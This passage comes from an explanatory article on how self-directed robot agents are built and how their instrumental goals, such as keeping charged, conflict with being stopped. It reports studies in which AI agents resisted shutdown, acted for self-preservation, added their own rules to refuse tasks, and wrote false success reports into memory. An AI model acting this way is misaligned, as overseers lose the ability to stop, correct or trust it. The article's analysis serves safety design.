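# Self-directed embodied AI agents: how they are built and how their instrumental goals are controlled

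## What a self-directed robot agent is and what an instrumental goal is

A self-directed embodied agent is a robot in which a multimodal AI model, one that takes in images as well as text, keeps a lasting memory, reviews its own past conduct and sets some of its own goals. "Embodied" means that the system senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated. Such an agent may come to pursue instrumental goals, such as protecting its power supply, its continued operation or its freedom of action, because these help with whatever else it is doing. Its builders want some of this behavior, since a robot must keep its battery charged to be useful. They also want the robot to stop when told to, which can conflict with these goals.

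### One cycle of a patrol robot

One example is a wheeled robot that patrols an office building at night. It has a camera, a battery, a charger on the ground floor and a red stop button on its back. At 2:10 a.m. it is standing in a third-floor corridor with 38 per cent charge left.

The cycle begins with sensing. Software turns the camera image and the battery reading into a short description: "corridor, fire door ajar, battery at 38 per cent". This goes to the reasoning model, the multimodal model that interprets the scene, talks with people and chooses the next step. The model also receives the instruction to patrol and any records of the corridor in the robot's memory, including one from the previous night, when the fire door was shut. It chooses to send the robot to look at the door.

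The reasoning model passes its instruction to a motor model, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns the instruction and camera images into movement. An action check, a component outside the reasoning model, can change or block an action before the motors carry it out. For instance, it might block a route down the stairs.

After the robot moves, it records what it did, what it saw before and after, whether the action worked and how much charge it used. Records that survive the end of a task or a restart and influence later decisions make up the robot's persistent memory. At the end of the shift, the robot reviews its past actions and changes its plans, skills, rewards or goals, a step called reflection. If it reached its charger with 6 per cent left, it may write itself a note to turn back sooner.

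The stop button is separate from these steps. Pressing it triggers the stop function, which is the hardware and software that bring the robot to a safe state. The stop function has to work at any point in the cycle.

Yan, Jia and Yang (2026), in *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, describe much the same loop and contrast it with the older pipeline, in which a robot sensed the scene, estimated its state, planned an action and executed it. The pipeline still works well for a task with clear boundaries, but less well for a robot that returns every night to a building that people have rearranged during the day. Yan and colleagues also caution against overestimating the reviewing step, which at present mostly changes written procedures, notes on past failures and data for later training. A patrol robot can learn overnight to turn back sooner, but it can't learn a new physical skill, such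 as climbing a ladder, that way.

### Three degrees of self-direction

Self-direction is the agent's ability to choose or revise some of its goals without a new human instruction. A robot's degree of self-direction depends on which decisions people leave to it.

The least self-directed agents choose only their steps. A person says "check every door on the third floor by four o'clock", and the robot works out the order, the route and what to do about a locked door. Even an agent with this little freedom can cause problems. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model given only a patrol task acted to prevent its robot dog's shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials.

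An agent with more self-direction chooses its own tasks under a standing mission. Given the mission "look after this building at night", for example, a robot would decide what to do each night. *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled four-legged robot with an arm that operated in a multi-floor office building and rode the lifts by pressing the buttons itself. A person supplies three sentences of personality, from which a language model writes an "ultimate goal" and a list of daily goals. Each evening the model rereads the day's records and rewrites the list. For the personality called Working, the ultimate goal was to be an efficient partner that completes every task while ensuring its endurance. Its list for the second day included "pause task if battery < 30%", an item no person had written.

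At the far end, the agent revises the mission itself. The patrol robot might conclude after a month that its real job is to help the cleaners, or that its own safety matters more than the doors. Liu and colleagues' design goes some way toward this. It keeps the ultimate goal fixed, but the nightly review also adjusts the reward function, the formula that scores possible actions for the planner. By the third day, the Working list made a safe return home the highest priority and included an instruction to refuse tasks on other floors when energy was short. The mission statement still called for completing every task, so locking its wording does not necessarily lock what the robot pursues.

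Self-direction is different from skill. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) grades robots on five levels, from completing a single task to all-purpose work, using criteria such as range of senses, speed of response and ability to generalise. Liu and colleagues' robot, which picks from 19 fixed actions, is modest by that standard, but it decides for itself what to do, while a far more capable robot might do nothing without an order.

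### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. If the patrol robot's final goal is to check the building, then reaching the fire door and keeping its battery charged are instrumental goals.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applies the distinction between final and instrumental goals to survival. People seem to value staying alive for itself. An artificial agent need not, but it still has a reason to survive if its goal concerns the future and its survival would help achieve that goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises this: some instrumental goals would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

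Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but to have a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. If the robot charges its battery only so that it can patrol, cancelling all future patrols removes its reason to charge.

The argument for self-preservation is conditional, and it is easy to lose the conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states them compactly. An agent's criterion favours carrying on only when

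V(continue) > V(stop),

where V is the value the criterion assigns to each policy, with all consequences and costs included. The inequality can fail because the task is complete, because another system can take over, or because the criterion itself gives weight to safety and authorised interruption. Even where it holds, a preference for continuing is not yet shutdown resistance, which is action by an agent that prevents, delays or evades being switched off. For that the agent needs a policy that acts on the preference and some action that can affect the interruption. A patrol robot whose button cuts motor power through a relay that no software can reach may "prefer" to go on and be unable to do anything about it.

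Driving to the charger is not shutdown resistance either, and it becomes a control problem only when it conflicts with what a person has asked for. Designers want the robot to give way in such cases. They call this corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by authorised people.

What a robot tries to preserve depends on what counts as its "self". Bostrom observes that software agents able to copy themselves may have little reason to protect any particular physical object. This only partly applies to a patrol robot, because somebody can copy its model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), but it still needs its wheels to patrol. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists other candidates from earlier work, including the running instance, the weights, the persona and the whole system built around the model. A robot that gives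 up its battery without resisting might therefore still guard its memory files.

### Four reasons to drive back to the charger

A patrol robot with 20 per cent of its battery left drives back to its charger. Security footage of the trip could look the same for four quite different machines.

In one, the trip follows a programmed rule. An engineer wrote "below 20 per cent, go home", and nothing in the robot represents why.

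Another machine made the trip because its reasoning model compared finishing the corridor now with charging first, and found that charging first would get more doors checked by morning. Battery level matters in this machine only because it affects how many doors get checked.

A third machine values the charge for itself. Its designers gave it an intrinsic reward, a reward produced inside the agent and not by success at a user's task, and this one pays out for a full battery. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives the contrast between valued survival and useful survival a formal shape. An agent with continuation as its terminal objective maximises the expected value of

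Σ γᵗ · 1[aliveₜ],

where the bracket counts 1 for every time step t at which the agent still exists and γ, a number below 1, discounts later steps. An agent for which survival is only a means maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ · rₜ, where rₜ is the ordinary reward at each step. Survival appears nowhere in the second formula, but an agent that no longer exists collects no more reward.

The fourth machine imitates the human writing its reasoning model learned from, in which people, and many fictional robots, do not want to die. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat this as a route to self-preservation separate from reward seeking, since a model that copies human goals may copy self-preservation with them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes one hypothesis for how this could happen, in which later training assembles the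 assistant's character from fragments of many speakers in the original text, so its values come from whatever those fragments contain. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives the idea some experimental support. When researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters, traits of those characters appeared in the AI assistant. A robot could plausibly acquire a fear of running out of power in the same way, and this could affect its charging habits, but that is an inference.

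Real systems mix these sources. Liu and colleagues tested five personalities in a simulator in which an empty battery ended the run, and all five ran flat on the first day. In the nightly review, a model rather than an engineer then wrote battery thresholds as a means to other goals. The same review strengthened the reward for self-preservation. The Playful personality, for example, set itself a threshold of 35 per cent for exploring and later raised it to 40. By the third day every personality lasted 24 hours and finished with between 72 and 100 per cent of its charge. The threshold also reduced Playful's exploring from 29.2 to 17.1 per cent of its actions. On the physical robot, Liu and colleagues attribute a trip to the charger directly to a "self-preservation goal".

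The source of the behaviour matters because it determines what will change it. Suppose a guard cancels the patrol and tells the robot to stay where it is, with 15 per cent charge left. The rule-following robot still drives off to charge unless its programmer foresaw the case, and somebody has to edit the rule to stop it. The planning robot no longer has a reason to charge tonight. If it is planning for tomorrow's patrol, news that another robot will cover it may be enough to make it stay. Cancelling the patrol makes no difference to the robot that values charge in itself, so somebody has to change its reward. The imitating robot's response could depend a good deal on the guard's wording, since "wait here" and "we're scrapping you" evoke different stories.

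The best evidence that such differences are real comes from text-based agents, not robots. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models face decisions about their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and identified self-preservation by what the agent did, whatever its reason. Among the episodes that showed self-preservation, agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent and the task in 30 per cent. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all episodes, while cases citing the task stayed at 12 per cent. When the work was made less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task roughly halved, while cases citing its own fate stayed about the same. A stated reason need not be the true one, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and these comparisons rest on 12 base scenarios with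 a similar plot. Still, it would be odd for the stated reasons to change so selectively if they had no connection to why the agents acted.

Watching the robot more closely will not always reveal the source, because, as Altman points out, an agent that values survival for itself and one that merely uses it can behave identically in most environments. Altman proposes a statistical test on a compressed representation of the agent's behaviour. The test separated the two perfectly on gridworld agents, simple programs on a small grid whose objectives Altman knew in advance, but it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of one group of control agents. It is still far from working on a physical robot. For now a designer learns more by changing the circumstances, as Zhang and colleagues did, and by knowing how the robot got its goals.

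### Where the two ideas come from

Self-directed robots and the concept of an instrumental goal have separate histories. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT began building robots from layers of simple behaviours that each linked sensors to motors fairly directly. A low layer kept the robot from hitting things, a layer above it made the robot wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. Brooks's "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) and Ronald Arkin's textbook *Behavior-Based Robotics* (1998) are landmarks of this approach. Other designers of the 1990s added a slow planner on top of the fast reactive layers. Such a robot could keep its battery charged without reasoning about why it needed to.

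The two histories met briefly at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Arkin had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish the subject were chess machines. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro took up the remark and argued that even a chess robot could do harm. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so by its own values any action that lets people switch it off scores very low. It would also seek space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. Omohundro's accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the conference proceedings in 2008, called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that some members of early audiences reacted badly and stood up to shout, while a nine-year-old nephew followed the logic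 easily.

Bostrom accepted the idea but objected to the word "drive," which suggests an inner pull that willpower might resist. Nobody says that people have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing is useful for nearly everything else they want.

Stuart Russell brought the argument back to robots with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) quotes this line against critics who held that a machine would resist being switched off only if somebody had programmed it to protect itself. The paper also notes that Alan Turing, in a 1951 radio address, spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Whether the coffee robot would let anyone turn it off depends on its objective and on what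 it can reach.

### The order of the design decisions

Someone designing or evaluating such a robot can consider the design decisions in the order in which they constrain one another. The control architecture comes first because the split between the reasoning model and the motor model determines what a bad decision can affect. Memory comes second because, without it, no goal the agent sets for itself lasts beyond a restart. The last two are reflection, which determines what the agent may rewrite, and the source of its goals, which can be a person's instruction, a standing mission or an intrinsic reward.

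Once those four are settled, the designer can predict which instrumental goals the design will produce and choose tests accordingly. The designer then sets the limits, starting with the objective, which should give the agent no reason to resist being stopped. Action checks cover cases where the objective turns out to be wrong. The stop function comes last and must not depend on the other limits, since people will need it most when those have failed.

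## Dividing control between a reasoning model and a motor model

When a guard tells a patrol robot to check a fire door, the robot has to interpret the instruction and then adjust its steering many times a second to avoid hitting anything. Models that interpret instructions well tend to be slow, and fast motor models often account for little beyond the next few seconds. Designers currently have three ways to arrange the work. A reasoning model can call a motor model as a tool, giving it one short instruction at a time. A single end-to-end model can turn images and words into movements, with no readable step in between. A general language model, like those used for conversation and programming, can issue the movement commands itself.

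The choice of how to divide control matters for instrumental goals because it determines where in the machine a plan such as "charge first" forms, and whether anyone can see it before the robot moves.

### Following one instruction through Gemini Robotics 2

Google's robots are the best-known example of the tool-calling design. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), a reasoning model that called digital tools and wrote multi-step plans. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the next generation, which came out in July 2026. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, plans and tracks progress. Its motor model is a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2. A smaller VLA can run on the robot's own computer where the internet connection is slow or missing.

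Parada gives the example of asking Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. With both models running, the instruction would pass through the stages below. The tool calls are illustrative.

In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that developers must declare a VLA or a navigation program as a tool before ER 2 can use it, and that they stream live video, audio or text into the model. To declare a tool, the developer names a function and describes what it does and what information it needs.

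ER 2 identifies the watering can on the table and the green bin on the bottom shelf from the camera image. It plans to fetch the can, carry it to the bin and put it inside. It might then call `move("pick up the watering can from the table")`. In this example, the motor model receives no other information about the plan.

The VLA combines the sentence with current camera images to produce movement, but it may not command every motor itself. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a related setup in which the on-device Gemini VLA controls a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid. The VLA sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, but for the legs it gives only a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, converts these outputs into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. Each VLA output covers 1.6 seconds of movement, and the VLA doesn't plan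 again until the robot has finished that movement.

While the robot moves, ER 2 watches the video to judge how much of the current step is complete. In Hansen and Xu's tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20 per cent complete to 80–100 per cent, and chose the right band 57.4 per cent of the time. It did better at finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. The 57.4 per cent score looks low for a model that decides when to start the next step, although choosing a neighbouring band counts as an error and may do no harm.

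If the can slips, ER 2 can find the last successful step and resume from there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). If the robot is holding the can, ER 2 makes the next call, which it can prepare while the arm is still moving so that the robot doesn't have to pause between steps.

This arrangement lets a developer change the body or the motor model without replacing the planner. Hansen and Xu also connected ER 2 to Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, through Spot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm, and had the robot fetch snacks.

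Google used this freedom in November 2026, when it released a new VLA. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page advertises control of whole humanoid bodies and of hands with 22 independent movements, but version 2 could already do both. A factory trial with Mercedes-Benz is more informative. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the ER model tracked the workflow while version 2.5 controlled the hands and arms of an Apollo 2, and that the pair picked and packed parts with a 96 per cent success rate. The division of labour therefore stayed the same. The success rate is good for a humanoid, but a robot that packs 500 parts in a shift would still get 20 wrong.

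### How a motor model turns noise into movement

A VLA usually produces a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, because running a large network for every tiny motion would make the robot slow and jerky. π0, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence published in 2024, produces 50 commands at a time, enough for one second on a robot that takes 50 commands per second.

Suppose the people who recorded the training examples sometimes reached around the left of a vase to get the can and sometimes around the right. A network that predicts the average of their movements will send the hand into the vase. π0 avoids this by using flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one of the good sequences of movements.

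In training, the computer takes a recorded action sequence A and a random sequence ε of the same size, and mixes them:

x(τ) = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A

Here x(τ) is the partly formed sequence, and τ (tau) runs from 0, where x is pure noise, to 1, where x is the recorded movement. τ measures progress in the calculation, not physical time, and the robot can wait for the calculation to finish before it moves.

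As τ increases, x travels in a straight line from ε to A, so its velocity is A − ε. The network v learns to predict this velocity by minimising

E ‖ v(x(τ), τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²,

where o is the observation (the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions), the double bars with the square measure how far the prediction is from the true velocity, and E is the average over many recordings, random sequences and values of τ.

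On the real robot there is no recording to aim for. The VLA draws a fresh random sequence x(0) = ε and follows the velocity field that the network has learned:

dx/dτ = v(x(τ), τ, o).

The left side is the rate at which the sequence changes as τ increases. In practice the computer takes a few small steps of size δ:

x(τ + δ) = x(τ) + δ · v(x(τ), τ, o).

π0 takes ten steps with δ = 0.1. For a single joint, suppose the noise begins at −0.4 radians and the network predicts a constant velocity of 1.0. Each step adds 0.1, and after ten steps the command is 0.6 radians. Real predictions change along the way. At first x is almost all noise and could lead to many recorded movements, so the network predicts an average direction. As x starts to resemble a reach around the left of the vase, the predictions pull it further that way.

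Two runs of such a robot can differ even if the scene and the instruction are identical, because each starts from different noise. One safe reach past the vase in a test therefore doesn't show that the next will be safe. Inspecting the half-formed sequences doesn't help either, since they are only lists of intermediate joint positions.

### Helix and the cost of delay

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, announced Helix in February 2025, an end-to-end system with a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second. The fast part, System 1, has 80 million parameters and commands the upper body 200 times a second. Helix 02, from January 2026, added System 0, which handles balance and coordination 1,000 times a second.

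Helix is structured much like Google's design, but with an important difference. ER 2 can send its motor model a sentence, while System 2 sends System 1 a latent vector, a list of numbers that acquired its meaning when Figure trained the two networks together. A vector can carry details that a sentence would leave out, such as exactly where to grip a crumpled bag, but nobody can read it. Figure also trained Helix successfully with ordinary regression, without flow matching, presumably because the vector often determines which way to reach and so leaves fewer possible motions to average.

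Both companies divide the work by speed because a moving robot covers ground while its model is thinking. A robot moving at 1 m/s whose reasoning takes 2 seconds travels

1 m/s × 2 s = 2 m

before its next decision. Its reaction to a surprise can be even later. If a cleaner steps into the corridor just after the camera takes a picture, the decision based on that picture ignores the cleaner. The model sees the cleaner in the next picture and needs another 2 seconds to respond, by which time the robot has gone nearly 4 metres. To keep that distance under half a metre by slowing down, the robot would have to crawl at about 0.12 m/s.

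The problem is worse for legged robots, which fall over if they react too late. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. The language models tested at Anthropic made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

| Component | New output | Distance between outputs at 1 m/s |
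|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing each movement (Berman and colleagues) | 0.2–0.4 times a second | 2.5–5 m |
| On-device Gemini VLA on a G1 (*CLIFT*) | every 1.6 seconds | 1.6 m |
| Helix, System 2 | 7–9 times a second | 11–14 cm |
| Rate needed for legged joint control (Berman and colleagues) | about 83 times a second | 1.2 cm |
| Helix, System 1 | 200 times a second | 5 mm |
| Helix 02, System 0 | 1,000 times a second | 1 mm |

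These components do different jobs, so the table isn't a ranking. For instance, the G1's lower controller keeps correcting the robot's balance during the 1.6 seconds, but it can't detect that the guard has just changed the instruction. If something can go wrong faster than the reasoning model can respond, a faster component has to handle it. This applies to stopping as well as to balance.

### General language models at the controls

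Given those speeds, a general language model seems a poor choice to control a robot, and in July 2026 the evidence mostly supported that view. Berman and colleagues gave several models control of simulated and real robots, through interfaces that ranged from setting the force of each motor to steering a ready-made controller. They paused the simulator while each model was thinking, so delay didn't affect the simulated results. Even so, no model got a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor. When models chose each movement of a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks.

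The researchers changed the interface slightly so that the models could place a cursor on the camera image and ask what was at that point and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent.

The same researchers also had language models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, by accepting, adjusting or replacing each movement it proposed. This worked far better than direct control, but on familiar tasks every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview did worse because it overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A reasoning model may therefore be most useful on tasks that the motor model's training doesn't cover, while on familiar tasks it can help by interfering less.

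In tests on a physical robot dog, a Unitree Go2, none of the models could complete one loop of an office corridor by vision alone, a failure that would matter for a patrol robot. Some missed the opening to a corridor. Others treated the robot as having already turned into a corridor when it hadn't, then turned it again or sent it the wrong way. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it.

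By November, newer models did much better, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put general language models in control of a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models worked inside coding software, so they could write and run programs to move the robot. The firm gave each model ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher and watering plants.

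For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes. It could keep only the notes, code and other files it had written. It was then scored in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. Details of the task also changed, such as the melody or the height of the shelf. Each scored episode started from a fresh copy of the files, so the model couldn't use what it learned in one scored episode in the next.

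GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 episodes that involved the piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and in 31 of the other 70. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

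These results don't show how often a real humanoid would succeed in a real kitchen. With ten episodes per task, a single lucky grasp raises a task's success rate by ten percentage points. A household robot also won't get five practice runs before every new chore. Because the task and the interface both differ from those Berman and colleagues used, it is hard to say how much of the progress since July comes from better models.

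Other comparisons disagree about whether general models have overtaken specialised ones. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models take first and second place on the company's index of robot skill, ahead of every model designed for robots. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report, describes a simulated contest between slightly older models. Four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model, Paimon, at complex handling such as opening doors and pouring. They were also slow. In one set of trials the full system averaged 32.5 minutes, and 58 minutes without feedback about how far each movement had missed. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

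Tool calls currently look like the best choice for the patrol robot. Its work needs little dexterity, and ordinary navigation software with a map can handle the corridors that the language models failed to navigate. A robot that folds laundry needs a good VLA whatever else its designer chooses.

### What an overseer can inspect

Suppose the guard tells the patrol robot to wait where it is, and the robot then decides to go and charge. In a tool-calling design, the robot writes this decision as a line of text, such as `navigate_to("charger")`, before it moves. An overseer can log the decision and compare it with the guard's instruction, and an action check can block it. The written plan may also include a reason, such as "battery low, charge before continuing".

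The model's stated reason is weaker evidence than its call, because the model can write a reason that isn't the real one, whereas a call to the navigation program does send the robot to the charger. But even an accurate call doesn't fully describe what the robot will do. The motor model may knock over the vase while carrying out a harmless instruction like "Pick up the watering can." ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google benchmark, tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, but someone also has to check the movements.

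With an end-to-end model, there may be nothing to check except the movements. Software can compare these with limits on speed, force or location, which will catch an arm swing that is too fast. A wrong purpose is much harder to catch, because a robot going to the charger makes the same movements as one going to the next door until their routes diverge. Some VLAs produce text (Gemini Robotics 1.5 could write short thoughts before it moved), but these thoughts only influence the movement, whereas blocking a tool call prevents it.

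A language model that controls the robot directly leaves behind commands or programs. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for robots, sees this as an advantage, and *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes agents that write "interpretable code" for robots. People can read the code if they have time before it runs. The greater risk is what the code can access. A tool-calling model can use only the functions that a developer has declared, unless one of them gives it wider access. A model that writes and runs its own programs might also be able to change the battery settings or the software that detects the stop button, unless the builder has blocked access to them.

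For this reason Berman and colleagues want evaluators to treat a model's level of access as part of the system they are testing. A language model that fails at moving joints may be capable when it can call a good motor model, so a test of the language model alone will underestimate what the robot can do. A developer who installs a better VLA, as Google did in November, should test the whole robot again even if the reasoning model hasn't changed.

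## Giving the agent a lasting memory

A reasoning model's weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it, so it doesn't learn from a night's patrol. Its context, the text and images it can take into account at once, starts each session with only what other software puts there. For a patrol robot to use on Tuesday the fact that the fire door was ajar on Monday, a system outside the model has to store that fact and retrieve it. The same store may hold the robot's notes on when to charge and people's rules on when to stop, so a badly designed memory can affect the robot's goals as well as its information.

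### What a robot can store

The simplest record is an event log, such as the patrol robot's list of its actions and their results. A log uses few resources, but it keeps only what seemed worth recording at the time, whereas images keep more. *Learning to Live* (2026) gives the example of a desktop that seems incidental when a robot sees it during a patrol. A later question may depend on a detail that nobody extracted when the robot passed.

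Many robots map objects with a scene graph, which lists their positions and relations such as "on" or "inside". Facts about people are often stored as plain text. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a robot system that keeps users' preferences and standing instructions in text files, with dated notes on each day's conversations. *CarryOn* (2026) adds reference pictures, so that someone who has shown the robot their mug can later tell it to "go pick up mine". People would least like a stranger to read these personal records, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that attackers could extract private data from them.

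A robot can also store skills, as written procedures or as code. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes AMP1+, a system in which agents leave notes and programs in a shared folder for later agents. On new layouts of 42 tasks, agents that could keep both succeeded 84.1 per cent of the time, averaged over task categories. Stored code needs more care than a stored fact because a later agent can run it.

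### From writing a record to deleting it

Suppose the building's staff move the charger from the lobby to the loading bay. The robot drives to the lobby, finds no charger, and eventually discovers it in the bay. Software can save the raw camera images or have a model write a summary, such as "charger now in loading bay, seen 23:52". A useful record also includes the source of the information, which here is the robot's own camera.

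The next night the battery runs low and the software searches for records about the charger. It usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and picks the records whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Some systems also search by place and time. ReMEmbR, one of the systems in *Agentic Robotics* (2026), stores descriptions of video with locations and timestamps, so the reasoning model can look up what the robot saw, where and when, without receiving the whole video.

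The software then puts the retrieved records into the model's context, next to the instruction and the current camera image. There, a line from a guard can look identical to one from the robot's own notes. The system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence* treats retrieved memories as background for planning and never as commands to the robot. The agent must still look at the current scene and send its request through a gateway, and software on the robot runs the real-time safety checks.

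The old record about the lobby now needs correcting. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) revises its memory when an observation conflicts with a record, an action moves or removes an object, or a person makes a correction. *CarryOn* rejects the robot's next plan if the robot has seen something new and the plan doesn't include a memory update. One change can affect several records. *Agentic Robotics* points out that when a robot picks up a cup, the memory should show the cup in the gripper and no longer on the table.

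According to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), the vector databases that hold embeddings typically mark a record as deleted without erasing it, and removing it permanently takes another, resource-intensive step. Summaries and skills that the robot derived from the record may also survive.

### Which form of memory works best

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using a benchmark of 53 tasks in a simulated office, photography studio, home and clinic. In the first phase of each task, a simulated two-armed robot follows a script while its memory system records what happens, with no information about what will be asked later. In the second phase, the model starts with an empty context and receives a question, such as which room the satchel is in, or a job, such as fetching the orange mug from among similar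 ones. It must answer or submit a complete plan from memory alone. It cannot go and look again, as a real robot could, because that would hide the memory failures the researchers wanted to measure.

All six forms of memory included a text record of the objects the robot detected, what people told it and whether its actions worked. One form had only this record. Three added written descriptions of the camera frames, of up to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per frame. One added the frames themselves, and one added both frames and scene graphs. The main results are for the model Gemini 3.7 Flash, with five ways of organising the records and three runs of each combination.

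| What the memory held | Tasks completed | Model cost of writing, per 1,000 steps | Model cost of reading, per successful action request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 39% | $9.30 | $0.055 |
| Text and 64-token descriptions | 56% | $11.08 | $0.062 |
| Text and 256-token descriptions | 59% | $11.76 | $0.054 |
| Text and 1,024-token descriptions | 60% | $12.09 | $0.051 |
| Text and frames | 70% | $9.30 | $0.047 |
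| Text, frames and scene graphs | 75% | $9.30 | $0.049 |

The model completed 3 of the 53 tasks with no memory, and all of them with the relevant facts written by hand. The text-only score is a slightly unfair measure of text because the researchers left out colour and texture. The descriptions are a better comparison, and making them sixteen times longer gained only four percentage points. Frames helped most when the robot had to tell similar objects apart (73 per cent against 55 for the longest descriptions), while scene graphs helped with layout. Saving frames also takes fewer resources than writing descriptions because no model has to describe them, though these figures don't count disk space.

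Frames with scene graphs worked best for all three models tested, but the ranking of the other formats depended partly on the model. GLM 5.3 Flash did better with long descriptions (45 per cent) than with frames alone (41 per cent). The way the records are organised matters more as they accumulate. When Wang and colleagues joined the histories of 10 or 11 tasks, success with frames and a simple running transcript fell from 68 to 28 per cent, because the transcript had become too long for the model to read the older entries. With named pages that a model kept up to date, success hardly changed (63 and 64 per cent). Letting a model choose which frames to keep saved space but lowered success under every method of organisation the researchers tried.

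They also ran two demonstrations on a physical robot. In one, it threw away a soda can and later fetched the fruit that had been next to it. Both worked, using a map that people had labelled by hand, but two trials are too few to show how often such a robot would fail.

For the patrol robot, these results favour keeping images along with a map and organising the text by place or subject.

### When the robot reports on itself

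In an earlier test, from March 2026, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues connected language models to a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room home (*From Language to Action*). The agent's working memory, for the current task, consisted of the model's context and a scratchpad for plans. Its episodic memory, for past tasks, was a searchable database of reports. The model wrote these reports itself at the end of each task, recording what it had done and whether it had succeeded.

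The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then swap the mug and the cube. It was tested with four models, all now well behind the best. Three completed the first task every time, and Qwen3 Coder completed it 80 per cent of the time. On the swap, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 trials, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5 per cent, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 44.4 per cent.

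Adding up to three past reports generally reduced the number of tool calls but had an inconclusive effect on success. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, and Qwen got slightly worse at the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect false reports were to blame. DeepSeek judged all its trials successful, including the quarter of its swaps that failed, and a later search could return such a report as an example to follow. Everything also started in the same place in every trial, which made old reports more useful than they would be in a building where people move things. The researchers suggest having a person or a separate model check each outcome before it enters memory, but they haven't tested this.

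### Why rules on stopping need their own place

A robot with months of records can't show them all to its model, so something has to rank them. *Generative Agents* (2023), which filled a simulated town with characters run by a language model, introduced a simple formula:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

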